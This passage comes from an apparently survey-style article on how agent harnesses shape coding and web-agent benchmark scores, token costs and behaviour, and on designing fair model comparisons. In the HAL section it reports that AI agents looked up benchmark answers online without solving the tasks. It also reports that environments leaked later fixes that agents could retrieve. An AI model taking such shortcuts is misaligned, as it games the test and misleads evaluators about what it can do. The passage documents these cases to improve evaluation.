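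Wang and colleagues also found that scores on the calculation and record tasks often differed mainly because agents gave no usable answer. For the same model, the share of attempts with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that agents answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With a Qwen model, the ZeroClaw harness reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. A reader who saw only the scores could mistake these unfinished attempts for worse calculation by the model.

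Huyut's results similarly suggest that larger effects come from withholding something the model needs. In four of his harnesses, the bank's rules or the relevant facts were directly available, and Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 88.5% to 93.6% of cases correctly. In the fifth, it had to search for the rules and its accuracy fell to 82.1%, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in all five harnesses. But a test for an interaction between model and harness gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence that the harness affects some models more than others is only suggestive.

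This may also help explain the 28-point gap on GAIA, where the harness's search and reading tools partly determine which questions a model can answer. Better tools also raised GAIA scores in the *OAgents* experiments. A coding agent, by contrast, can do most of its work with only a shell, and every harness in Liu and Han's study provides one.

### Harnesses often differ more in cost

Two harnesses with similar pass rates can use very different numbers of tokens. The table shows Liu and Han's average cost per attempt on the 45 hardest tasks, with both figures where two runs are available.

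| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (yuan) | 1.81, 2.09 | 0.97, 1.06 | 0.56, 0.52 |
| HY4-Preview (yuan) | 2.86, 2.42 | 4.13, 3.20 | 2.41, 1.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (yuan) | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (dollars) | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the two harnesses' costs were within 10% of each other.

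How much text a harness sends depends on its fixed instructions and tool descriptions, how much history it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The fixed part is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, and the harness sends it again at every step. Claude Code also appears to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the history. With GLM-5.3-Flash, this made its average step about 64% larger than mini-SWE-agent's, while the number of steps was similar.

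The harness with the shortest instructions can cost more to run than one with longer instructions. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent had the shortest instructions but averaged 141 steps per attempt, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Each extra step resent a growing history, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses and cost slightly more than Claude Code.

Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used 3.5 to 3.7 million in all three harnesses. How harnesses compare on price with one model is therefore a poor guide to how they compare with another.

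Vats and Golev report a much larger difference, though it is probably inflated. They found that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source coding agent. Goose's totals come to only about 560 to 750 tokens per step, which is too few for a full prompt, so the count probably leaves out much of the text that Goose sent. Vats and Golev also mention differences in token counting as a possible factor. The gap between OpenCode and the third harness, OpenHands-SDK, is more believable, at 1.4 times with one model and 1.8 times with the other.

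Using more tokens can sometimes improve the result. In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 used 24.5 million tokens in H3 and 16.5 million in H2, and its pass rate was 9 points higher in H3. The study did not give H2 an equal token budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra work rather than from H3's particular checks.

### Different behaviour, similar pass rates

A harness can change how an agent works much more than it changes how often the agent succeeds. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by 126 combinations of model and harness, most of them submitted to public leaderboards.

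To measure the effect of the harness, the study used three models that each appeared in six to eight harnesses (Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o). To measure the effect of the model, it compared 33 models in a single harness, mini-SWE-agent. It then calculated how much each factor explained the variation in features such as the share of steps spent searching, editing or testing. The harness explained more of the variation than the model in 44 of 63 comparisons. The main exception was a group of long attempts in which the agent kept exploring throughout, where the model explained more in 12 of 18.

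This result depends partly on which harnesses were in the sample. Agentless, for example, runs a fixed sequence of stages, so no model can make it behave like an agent that chooses its own steps. All the comparisons between models used a single simple harness, which may have made the models behave more alike. The leaderboard teams also chose their own pairings of model and harness. The count of 44 out of 63 is therefore good evidence that harnesses affect behaviour, but a less reliable measure of how much more they affect it than models do.

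Different behaviour can still lead to the same repair. In the online shop, one harness might have the model search for `final_price`, read the file and run the tests itself. Another might supply a map of the code and run the tests automatically. The first agent would take more steps and spend a larger share of them searching, but both could change `if discount:` to `if discount is not None:` and pass. Liu and Han found something similar on their hardest tasks when they measured how much the edited files overlapped between two attempts at the same task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed.

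The same behaviour can also have different causes. Ma and colleagues found that successful attempts tended to have fewer errors than failed ones in 47 combinations and more in 48. A high error rate may mean an agent is stuck, or that it is running many tests and fixing what they reveal. If a new harness doubles the number of errors, we cannot tell from that alone whether the agent's pass rate will rise or fall.

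Such patterns are hard to turn into advice. For example, testing after an edit was associated with success in 50 of the combinations Ma and colleagues studied and with failure in 33. But Dan and colleagues found that testing after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success for all three of their models, after accounting for the harness, the programming language and the length of the attempt. They studied newer models and looked only at the last edit, which may explain the difference. Both results are correlations, so neither shows that forcing an agent to run more tests would improve it.

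Agents with equal pass rates can also fail in different ways. In the experiment by Vats and Golev, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK each solved 50% of tasks with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 46% with MiniMax M2.5. OpenCode had no step limit in this setup, and it ran out of time in 15 of its 100 attempts. OpenHands-SDK reached its 40-step limit in at least 12. In another 14, it finished with a plausible but wrong solution, which OpenCode never did. A user of OpenHands-SDK would have had more faulty work to catch.

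## Is it fair to run every agent or model in one standard setup?

Running every model in the same harness fairly tests which model does best in that harness. It is a less fair test of what each model can do, because a harness may suit one model better than another. It also cannot show which harness is best. Standardizing the other parts of a setup, such as the tasks, machines and scoring, raises fewer problems.

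### What can be standardised

Suppose two companies want to test their coding agents on the bug in the online shop's `final_price` function. They could agree to share any of these layers.

| Layer | What both agents would share |
|---|---|
| Task environment | The same version of the shop's code, on identical machines, with no access to the later fix |
| Tools | The same search tool, returning the same results |
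| Harness | The same instructions, loop, context management and stopping rules |
| Model access | The same kind of connection to the model, with equivalent settings |
| Scoring | The same tests, run on the files as the agent left them |
| Logging | A record of every model call, tool call and token, in one format |

The companies are comparing their products if they share every layer except the tools and the harness, but if they share those too, only the models differ.

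Even the task environment is easy to get wrong. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 350 coding tasks, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found that some environments still contained the project's later history, including the correct fixes. An agent could look up the answer with ordinary version-control commands. When they deleted this history, none of the eight models they compared scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points.

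An agent's score can also depend on the interface used to reach the model. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and a widely used standard one. A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the provider Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version the day that version was released. Tests run before and after the switch covered different models, even if everything else was identical.

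### From a task to a score

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project led from Princeton University, has software that can run many agents on many benchmarks. A developer only has to wrap the agent in a Python function called `run`, which takes tasks and returns answers. An evaluation then goes through six stages:

1. HAL gets the task, and any files it needs, from the benchmark.
2. It starts an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine in the cloud, and copies the files there.
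3. It calls `run`, and the agent works on the task with its own harness.
4. During the attempt, HAL logs each model call with its token use and labels it with the task.
5. When the agent returns an answer or runs out of time, HAL collects the output and shuts the machine down.
6. It applies the benchmark's own scoring procedure and adds the accuracy and cost to the leaderboard.

HAL can use hundreds of machines at once, which cuts the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Harbor does a similar job for command-line agents, which it runs in containers (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *UniACE*). Both systems standardise what surrounds the agent but let each agent keep its own harness, so their scores still reflect the model and harness together.

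### What HAL found

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. It found that earlier work had run four or more of these models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. Readers comparing the models on the other seven had to rely on scores from different harnesses.

The team wrote a generalist harness, with the same tools and prompts for every benchmark, and compared it with specialist harnesses from earlier research. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the specialist scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialist scored higher in 11 of 12. The SWE-bench result is much stronger evidence, because if each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen less than 1% of the time, compared with about 15%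 for 9 to 3. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so using a single harness for all benchmarks seems to save money but reduce accuracy.

HAL ran most configurations only once because of the cost, so its smaller differences may be due to chance.

The team also used language models to search the logs for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of the results by hand. The main analysis covered 1,634 attempts on three benchmarks. It turned up several things that the scores had hidden:

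- In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the answers to the benchmark online and did not solve the task.
- In about 40% of failed attempts, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.
- AssistantBench told agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, but the harness told them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then submitted an explanation, which lowered their scores.

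On a separate benchmark for airline customer service, agents sometimes paid for a flight with the wrong credit card. The logs also showed that the specialist harness for this benchmark included test tasks among the examples in its prompt. The team had to discard those runs after paying for them. A standard harness with the same fault would have raised every model's score, and nobody would have noticed from the ranking alone.

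### Standard tools with different harnesses

A less restrictive option is to standardise the tools and let developers write the rest of the harness. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) did this for scientific research in *AstaBench*, a suite of 11 benchmarks with more than 2,400 problems, from finding papers to carrying out a whole project. They point out that an agent may do well at such tasks only because it has access to a better collection of papers.

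AstaBench therefore provides a search tool for scientific literature and a notebook in which agents can run Python code. Agents reach the search tool through MCP, and it can leave out papers published after a certain date. For one set of paper-finding tasks, agents see only papers from before June 2025, so the results do not change as new papers appear.

Bragg and colleagues tested 57 agents from 22 classes (agent designs that can run with different models). Their leaderboard accounts for each agent's tools and running cost. When two agents use the same search tool, a difference in their performance cannot come from a better collection of papers, but it can still come from the model, the prompts or the context management.

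Giving every agent the same tools is harder when the agents are finished products. If a company has built its agent around its own search engine, an evaluation that replaces that engine tests a product the company doesn't sell.

### A shared benchmark is not enough

Someone also has to write the adapter that connects each agent to the benchmark, and a poor one can ruin a comparison. Zheng and colleagues ran the assistant OpenClaw with the model GLM-5.1 through two adapters, three times each. It solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. (Liu and Han cite slightly different figures for this experiment.)

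With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its fix as a patch, a text that lists the changed lines in a strict format. A wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a patch unusable. In 69.1% of cases, the scoring software could not apply the patch. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the evaluation software worked out the changes, so fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply.

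Of the patches that applied, about 63% were correct with the minimal adapter and about 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap therefore came from the format of the answers. A reader who saw only the 19.3% might conclude that OpenClaw is bad at fixing bugs.

The full adapter has five functions, which create the agent, send it the task, save its records, delete it and set up its container. The benchmark handles everything else the same way for every harness. Each task comes with the same prompt, a one-hour limit, and no internet access except to reach the model. A 300-turn limit also applies to harnesses that support one. Each harness keeps its own system prompt, tools, memory and stopping rules, because the benchmark is meant to compare these.

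### The case for one harness

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models. It recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out how much the best AI systems can do.

An evaluator could instead write a special harness for each model. Epoch AI warns that this makes models harder to compare and risks "hill-climbing", which means changing the harness until the score on one benchmark goes up. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) supports that concern. It describes software that repeatedly revised a harness on one set of Terminal-Bench tasks and then tested it on others. On the new tasks, the revised harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, made no difference with GPT-5.4 and lowered the score by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini.

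*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, a February 2026 proposal by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for a standard harness. It compares the harness to a wind tunnel, where engineers test two wings in the same stream of air, rather than on different aircraft in different weather, so that any difference in the measurements comes from the wings.

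Under the proposal, every model would get the same planning instructions, the same history format, the same rules for tool requests and the same version of each environment. Benchmarks would keep their own tasks and tools. The standard would have numbered versions so it could change over time. Companies could still design their products as they liked, since the rules would apply only to tests that compare models.

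A standard setup could help because existing benchmarks use different prompts. One test of tool use has a prompt of about 200 words that only sets the format of the answer. The prompt in smolagents, a general-purpose library, is about 2,000 words long and includes worked examples and a planning procedure. If one model runs with the first prompt and another with the second, the comparison partly measures the prompts.

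The wind tunnel is an imperfect comparison, however, because developers train models in particular harnesses. A standard harness can therefore favour the models that were trained in it, an advantage that no wing gets from the air in a wind tunnel.

In May 2026, a team with the same first author, Pengyu Zhu, put much of the proposal into practice with UniACE, which runs seven benchmarks in one shared harness. Zhu, Li and colleagues used it to test 15 models in over 400,000 attempts. The benchmarks keep their own rules for success. For tasks that need the web, UniACE can replace live pages with saved copies. The table compares some UniACE scores with those from the benchmarks' own harnesses.

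| Tasks | Model | Original harness | UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| tau-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| tau-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| tau2-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

Some scores were higher in the shared harness than in the original ones, and others were lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher on the database tasks mainly because UniACE used structured tool calls. The original harness required actions as text and often failed to parse the model's replies.

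A stronger objection to using one harness comes from the retail tasks of tau-bench, which simulate customer service. GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 41 points in the original harness but trailed it by 27 in UniACE. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. On the benchmark's airline tasks, GPT-4o led by 6 points in UniACE. The retail result therefore seems to reflect a problem between GPT-4o and this harness more than the relative ability of the two models. Other differences may also explain some of the change, because the original scores came from earlier published runs.

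Zhu, Li and colleagues claim less for UniACE than the February proposal did for a unified framework. They say only that using a common harness makes it a known condition of the test, not that doing so removes the harness's effect.

### One harness may suit some models better

A new harness can raise every model's score and still change how the models rank. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes a harness developed by software using GPT-5.3-Codex. Seven models scored higher with it on Terminal-Bench than in their original setup, but the gains ranged from 3.8 to 23.3 points. GPT-4.1 and GLM-5 both scored 50.0% in the original setup, but GLM-5 led by 19.5 points with the new harness. Using either harness as the standard would have treated the two models identically, but the choice would have determined whether they appeared tied.

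HAL found a similar pattern on a web browsing benchmark, where Claude models did better in the harness BrowserUse and OpenAI's models in SeeAct.

One likely reason is that developers often train a model on records of an agent working in particular harnesses. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four such models on SWE-bench Verified, along with the two general models they were built from. Two of the four, SWE-Lego and Nebius, learned only from attempts in OpenHands.

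| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B (original) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

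Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score dropped 44 points in OpenCode because OpenCode could not parse the format of its tool requests, and most of those attempts contained no usable action. Which of the four trained models scores highest also depends on the harness. SERA leads in OpenHands, Nex-N1 in Claude Code and SWE-Lego in mini-SWE-agent, while SERA and Nebius tie in OpenCode.

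Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training causes the problem, since the two original models varied less between harnesses. The original models did vary less in percentage points, but the original Qwen3-32B solved 72% fewer tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, while Nebius solved 59% fewer. Training also helped every model in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego gained more there than in OpenHands, and the other three gained less. Nebius, for example, scored 24.5 points higher than its original model in OpenHands and 6.4 points higher in mini-SWE-agent. The trained models' OpenHands scores came from their developers, while Thangarajah and colleagues measured the other scores themselves, so different test conditions may explain part of the drop.

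A standard harness can make useful training look harmful. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that after supervised training, a model solved 24.7% of SWE-bench Lite in mini-SWE-agent, at least 10 points less than before. The same trained model solved 35.0% in a harness that the researchers had developed along with it, and the number of attempts that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64.

A model and a setup can be mismatched even when no tools are missing. In experiments with small web tasks, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) changed only how the harness presented information, leaving the best action unchanged. These changes alone could make a trained model fail on most tasks.

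Developers can reduce this dependence by training in several harnesses. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), mixing training data from OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent helped the models generalise in internal tests. Their later reinforcement learning, however, took place in the same harness that customers use. Nex-N1 was also trained on several formats, but it still scored much lower in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands.

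These trained models are fairly small, and the gaps between finished products running leading models are usually much narrower. An evaluator can also choose the standard harness carefully. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared each model's score in each harness with that model's best score in any harness. OpenCode came closest to those best scores overall and was about equally close for all three models. It would be a more reasonable standard for those models than a harness that suits only one of them.

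### A standard harness may understate what a model can do

If every model runs in a simple harness, the comparison may be fair, but all the scores may be too low. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three harnesses: a basic ReAct loop, one that wrote a full plan before starting, and one with separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On GAIA's middle level of difficulty, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by up to 28 points between harnesses and was lowest in the basic loop.

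Starace's 28-point gap excludes many attempts that were stopped by a software fault, mostly in the two more elaborate harnesses. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The basic loop also had a different web tool from the other two, so the gap does not come only from how the harnesses organised the work.

On these questions, Opus 4.7 gained more from the elaborate harnesses than the two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The harness with separate roles beat the basic loop for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A standard ReAct loop would therefore have understated the abilities of some models more than others.

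Starace also cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort to bring out its abilities and 62.2% with a lot. Evaluators call this effort "elicitation."

Such underestimates are a particular problem when testing whether a model could do something dangerous, because a low score in one harness, unlike a high score, doesn't settle whether the model can do it.

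METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, measures their "time horizons", the length of the tasks they can complete. According to Starace, METR's study spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning harnesses for two of the models, and less on the rest. METR treats the results as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do. This approach makes sense for measuring the best attainable performance, but the unequal effort makes the scores less suitable for ranking models.

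The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, develops Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Inspect standardises much of the surrounding work but does not require a particular harness. A companion package includes a basic ReAct agent for GAIA, which Starace used without changes. Evaluators can replace it with their own agent, as he did for the other two harnesses.

### Should the whole system be the unit?

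Another response is to stop trying to isolate the model. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* argues that researchers should evaluate an agent as a whole system with many settings, since that is what people use. In its experiment, agents had to find and run specialist scientific models, for example to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. The researchers varied five settings: the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the model. They ran all 432 combinations on each of four tasks.

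The information in the prompt had the largest effect, more than the time limit or the model's size. The effect of one setting also depended on others. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Asking the agent to check its answer hardly changed how it checked, but giving it a special tool for checking did. A test with a fixed harness would not have shown these effects.

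The prompts ranged from no extra information to a full recipe for the task, while the models were three sizes from one family, Qwen3.5. A wider choice of models might have changed the result, so the study does not show that information generally matters more than the model.

A more basic reply comes from Zhu, Sun and colleagues, who accept that products should compete as whole systems but regard which model contributes more in a fixed harness as a different question. A company choosing a model for its existing harness needs an answer to the second question. If Claude Code beats Codex, the company cannot tell from that result whether to switch to Anthropic's model or just copy something from Claude Code's harness.

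A standard harness can't be used to rank harness designs, because it leaves nothing to compare. To rank them, an evaluator has to hold the model fixed and vary the harness. Zheng and colleagues did this with seven harnesses and three models, running all 350 tasks three times for each pairing. Hermes scored highest with every model, but its margin over the other harnesses varied. The lightweight harness nanobot trailed it by 10.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and by only 2.1 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

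Even when every harness is tested with the same model, such a ranking partly reflects which harnesses the model has been trained to use. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* separates what a harness makes possible from how well a particular model currently uses it. In one experiment, a new harness let the model send several clicks at once. Training the model further in this harness produced better results than training it further in the old one. A harness that does badly in a comparison today could therefore do better once developers have trained models to use it.

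## What should a comparison hold fixed, vary and report?

A comparison should hold everything fixed except what it is meant to compare. Comparing models, testing a design idea and choosing a product therefore each require a different experiment.

| Question | Hold fixed | Vary | Report besides the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Tasks, machines, scoring, limits and harness | The model, and if possible the harness as a second factor | The harness, and the ranking in each harness |
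| Does a design idea help? | All of these except the component in question | That component, on several models | The gain with each model, and the extra tokens |
| Which product should a user choose? | Tasks, machines and scoring | The whole system, as shipped | Money and time per solved task |

A paper about a design idea should vary only that idea. In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, the improved harness H2 differed from the minimal harness H1 in several ways, including how it shortened history and when it retried. Pass rates rose by 3.5 to 7 points, but the grid cannot be used to tell which change was responsible. That was acceptable for a study of how much harnesses matter as a whole, but a paper proposing a new way to shorten history would have to keep everything else fixed. It would also need to test several models, because the effect of a design idea can differ between models. For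 example, planning nearly doubled the pass rate of the smallest model that Fan and colleagues tested and slightly lowered that of the strongest.

Model developers can leave out prices and compare models that took similar amounts of computing to train. Downstream developers, who build products on models, need the actual price, and Kapoor and colleagues show that substitutes for it can mislead. The model company Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart that used the number of active parameters (the parameters the model uses to process each token) in place of cost. The chart made Mixtral 8x7B appear to cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

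Product tests also have to resemble real use. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, the model receives a whole novel and all the questions about it at once. In that format, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that processes the whole book. Real users ask one question at a time, so a system that processes the whole book has to do so again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up passages then costs less than a twentieth as much, with roughly equal accuracy.

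Even running a product "as shipped" takes some judgment. Liu and Han ran their agents without internet access, but OpenCode downloads its search program on first use, so its search tools failed. The researchers installed the program in advance and reported results for both versions. With one Qwen model, the unmodified version scored 11 points lower on the 45 hardest tasks, too few to be sure that the missing program was the reason. They also listed conditions that they could not make equal, such as time limits, with a check on each.

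### Two models in two harnesses

Zhang and colleagues consider a factorial experiment with two models and two harnesses the minimum for deciding whether a gain comes from the model, the harness or the pairing. All four combinations should use the same task order, machines, scoring script, model settings and stopping rules. The two harnesses should differ in something likely to affect the results, such as how they shorten history or recover from errors.

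With the invented models A and B, the review harness lowered A's score by 2 points and raised B's by 12. The average of these changes describes neither model well, and a researcher who had run only one of the models could not have known that the harness affected the other so differently.

Testing four combinations cannot show how a third model would respond. It also measures the difference between the two models' gains less precisely than their average gain. If the gains are independent and equally uncertain, the difference has twice the standard error of the average, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many runs. A small experiment can easily miss a real interaction. It can also find one that mostly reflects the upper limit of the scale, since a model that already solves 95% of tasks can gain at most 5 points.

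Zhang and colleagues recommend counting how often the ranking of two models reverses between harnesses, and reporting a measure of the interaction called partial eta-squared:

```
η²  =  SS_interaction / ( SS_interaction + SS_error )
```

Each SS is a sum of squared deviations, and the error term comes from differences between repeated runs. The measure tends to be too high in small grids, and a high value does not mean that rankings reverse. It also depends heavily on how noisy the runs are. The formula gives about 0.92 when applied to the individual runs in the researchers' own three-by-three grid, although the interaction accounts for only about a tenth of the variance between the nine average scores. The value is high because the repeated runs agreed closely.

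### Which budget should be equal?

Researchers can count an equal budget in steps, tokens, money or time, and each choice favours some designs.

**Steps.** A step limit favours agents that do a lot in each step, for example by writing long replies or requesting several tools at once. It may also miss some of the work. Liu and Han's limit, for instance, applied only to the main conversation and did not count any calls by helper agents.

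A token limit favours agents that write little. Liu and Han counted finished attempts by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as failures if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens.

| Harness | Pass rate without a limit | Pass rate with the limit | Median output per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 82.7% | 53.5% | 6,400 tokens |
| OpenCode | 82.9% | 49.2% | 7,300 tokens |
| mini-SWE-agent | 82.7% | 33.7% | 9,900 tokens |

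Three practically equal harnesses now appear up to 20 points apart, with those that write less ranking higher. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the agents were not working to a limit and might have finished sooner with one. It also counts only output. The three harnesses cost almost the same per attempt on these tasks (0.143 to 0.148 yuan), so an equal money budget would probably have separated them much less.

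A money limit accounts for the different prices of input and output, but it depends on the provider's price list. The provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29% of the normal input price for recently processed text, and DeepSeek charges 3%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost 1.86 times as much as mini-SWE-agent. If the same tokens had been billed at DeepSeek's prices, Claude Code would have cost 2.09 times as much as mini-SWE-agent.

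**Time.** A time limit favours agents that work in parallel and models on fast servers. On the server that Liu and Han used for the Qwen models, each step took about twice as long in Claude Code as in the other harnesses, so they doubled its time limit. Agents may also use the same time differently. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each of four coding agents 12 hours and eight graphics processors to improve scientific machine-learning models. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 worked for essentially all 12 hours, reading results and starting new experiments. Codex usually started one long script early and waited for it to finish. The average improvement was 10.4% for Claude Code and 4.4% for Codex. Adding instructions for planning research and managing experiments roughly doubled both.

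A spending limit is usually the best single budget for testing a design idea, as long as it covers every model call the idea adds. Prices change, and Kapoor and colleagues want readers to be able to recalculate the cost, so researchers should also publish the token counts. A practical alternative is to set limits so high that few attempts reach them, record all four quantities, and compare pass rates at similar cost.

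### A worked plan

Suppose a team believes that a coding agent works better when the model summarises old history than when the harness simply replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder (masking). The team tests both methods with two models on 500 tasks and runs each combination three times:

```
2 methods × 2 models × 3 runs × 500 tasks  =  6,000 attempts
6,000 attempts × $0.40                     =  $2,400
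```

The price is realistic, since Liu and Han paid about as much to run Claude Opus 5.5 on their hardest tasks. But that model solves over 90% of the easier tasks, so the team should choose models with more room to improve.

Both methods have to shorten the context often enough to affect the results. In the study by Fan and colleagues, few attempts grew long enough to need shortening with a context limit of 128,000 tokens, so the two methods would usually do the same thing at that limit. The team therefore sets the limit at 32,000 tokens for both.

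The tasks, machines, tools, main prompt, step limit, model versions and reasoning settings stay the same. The harness starts shortening the history when it reaches a set length, which is the same for both methods. The team alternates between the methods so that a slow server or an unannounced change to a model affects both.

The number of recent steps to leave untouched should be chosen separately for each method, not simply copied from one to the other. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that a setting that suited masking in SWE-agent worked badly in OpenHands. The team tries three settings for each method and model on 50 practice tasks outside the 500, which takes another 600 attempts and costs $240.

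Before the main runs, the team writes down its claim: averaged over the two models, summaries raise the pass rate by at least 3 points. It also decides to include the cost of writing the summaries in the cost per solved task. If single runs of 500 tasks vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard errors will be:

```
gain with one model:             1.5 × √(2/3)  =  1.22 points
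average gain over two models:    1.22 / √2     =  0.87 points
difference between the gains:    1.22 × √2     =  1.73 points
```

The experiment then has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 2.4 points across the two models, a gain of 3.4 points with one of them, or a difference of 4.8 points between their gains. The table shows three invented results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

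| Gain with model A | Gain with model B | Average gain | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4.0 | +3.0 | +3.5 (1.8 to 5.2) | Summaries help, but perhaps by less than 3 points |
| +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 (−1.0 to 2.4) | The claim is wrong for these models and tasks |
| +6.0 | −1.0 | +2.5 (0.8 to 4.2) | Summaries help model A, and the average is a poor guide to either model |

The second result counts against the idea because the whole interval lies below 3 points. In the third, the gains differ by 7 points, with an interval from 3.6 to 10.4, so the models almost certainly respond differently. If the agent solves more tasks with summaries but also costs more to run, the team should give the agent with masking the same budget, for instance through a higher step limit, before crediting the summaries. These intervals describe performance on the same 500 tasks, and a claim about coding tasks in general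 would need wider ones.

A smaller team should cut the number of runs before the number of tasks or models. One run of each combination takes 2,000 attempts and costs $800. Three runs on a third of the tasks would cost about the same but provide weaker evidence about tasks outside the benchmark. Dropping a model would halve the cost but limit the conclusion to the remaining model. A single run cannot show how much the results vary, so the team should also rerun at least one combination, for another $200. With one run of each, the experiment would reliably detect only average gains of about 4 points, and the team should report this limit if it finds no gain.

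Cheaper models make larger experiments possible. Zhang and colleagues spent $216 on 1,800 attempts, or about 12 cents each. Liu and Han report a cost of roughly 0.15 yuan per attempt for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their larger task set. At that rate, all 6,000 attempts would cost about 900 yuan.

### The Harness Card

Other researchers can judge such an experiment only if they know what the harness did. Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark result come with a Harness Card, a description of the harness in seven layers. The last column of the table shows a completed card for the summary version of the harness in the plan above.

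| Layer | What to disclose | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container, no internet, 150 steps, 60 minutes |
| Tool | The tools, how the harness describes them, and their error messages | Shell and file editor; errors returned in full, up to 2,000 characters |
| Context | Length limit, method of shortening, search over old history, memory | 32,000 tokens; at 24,000 the model summarises all but the last 10 steps; no memory between tasks |
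| Scheduling | The loop, stopping rule, retries and use of helper agents | Basic loop; ends at the final message; three retries after connection errors; no helpers |
| Observability | What the harness logs, and whether others can inspect failures | Every model call, tool call and token count; public logs |
| Verification | Parsing, self-checks, tests and detection of repeated actions | Accepts only valid tool requests; no self-check |
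| Governance | Permissions, handling of passwords and keys, and human approval | Any command inside the container; no keys present; no approval needed |

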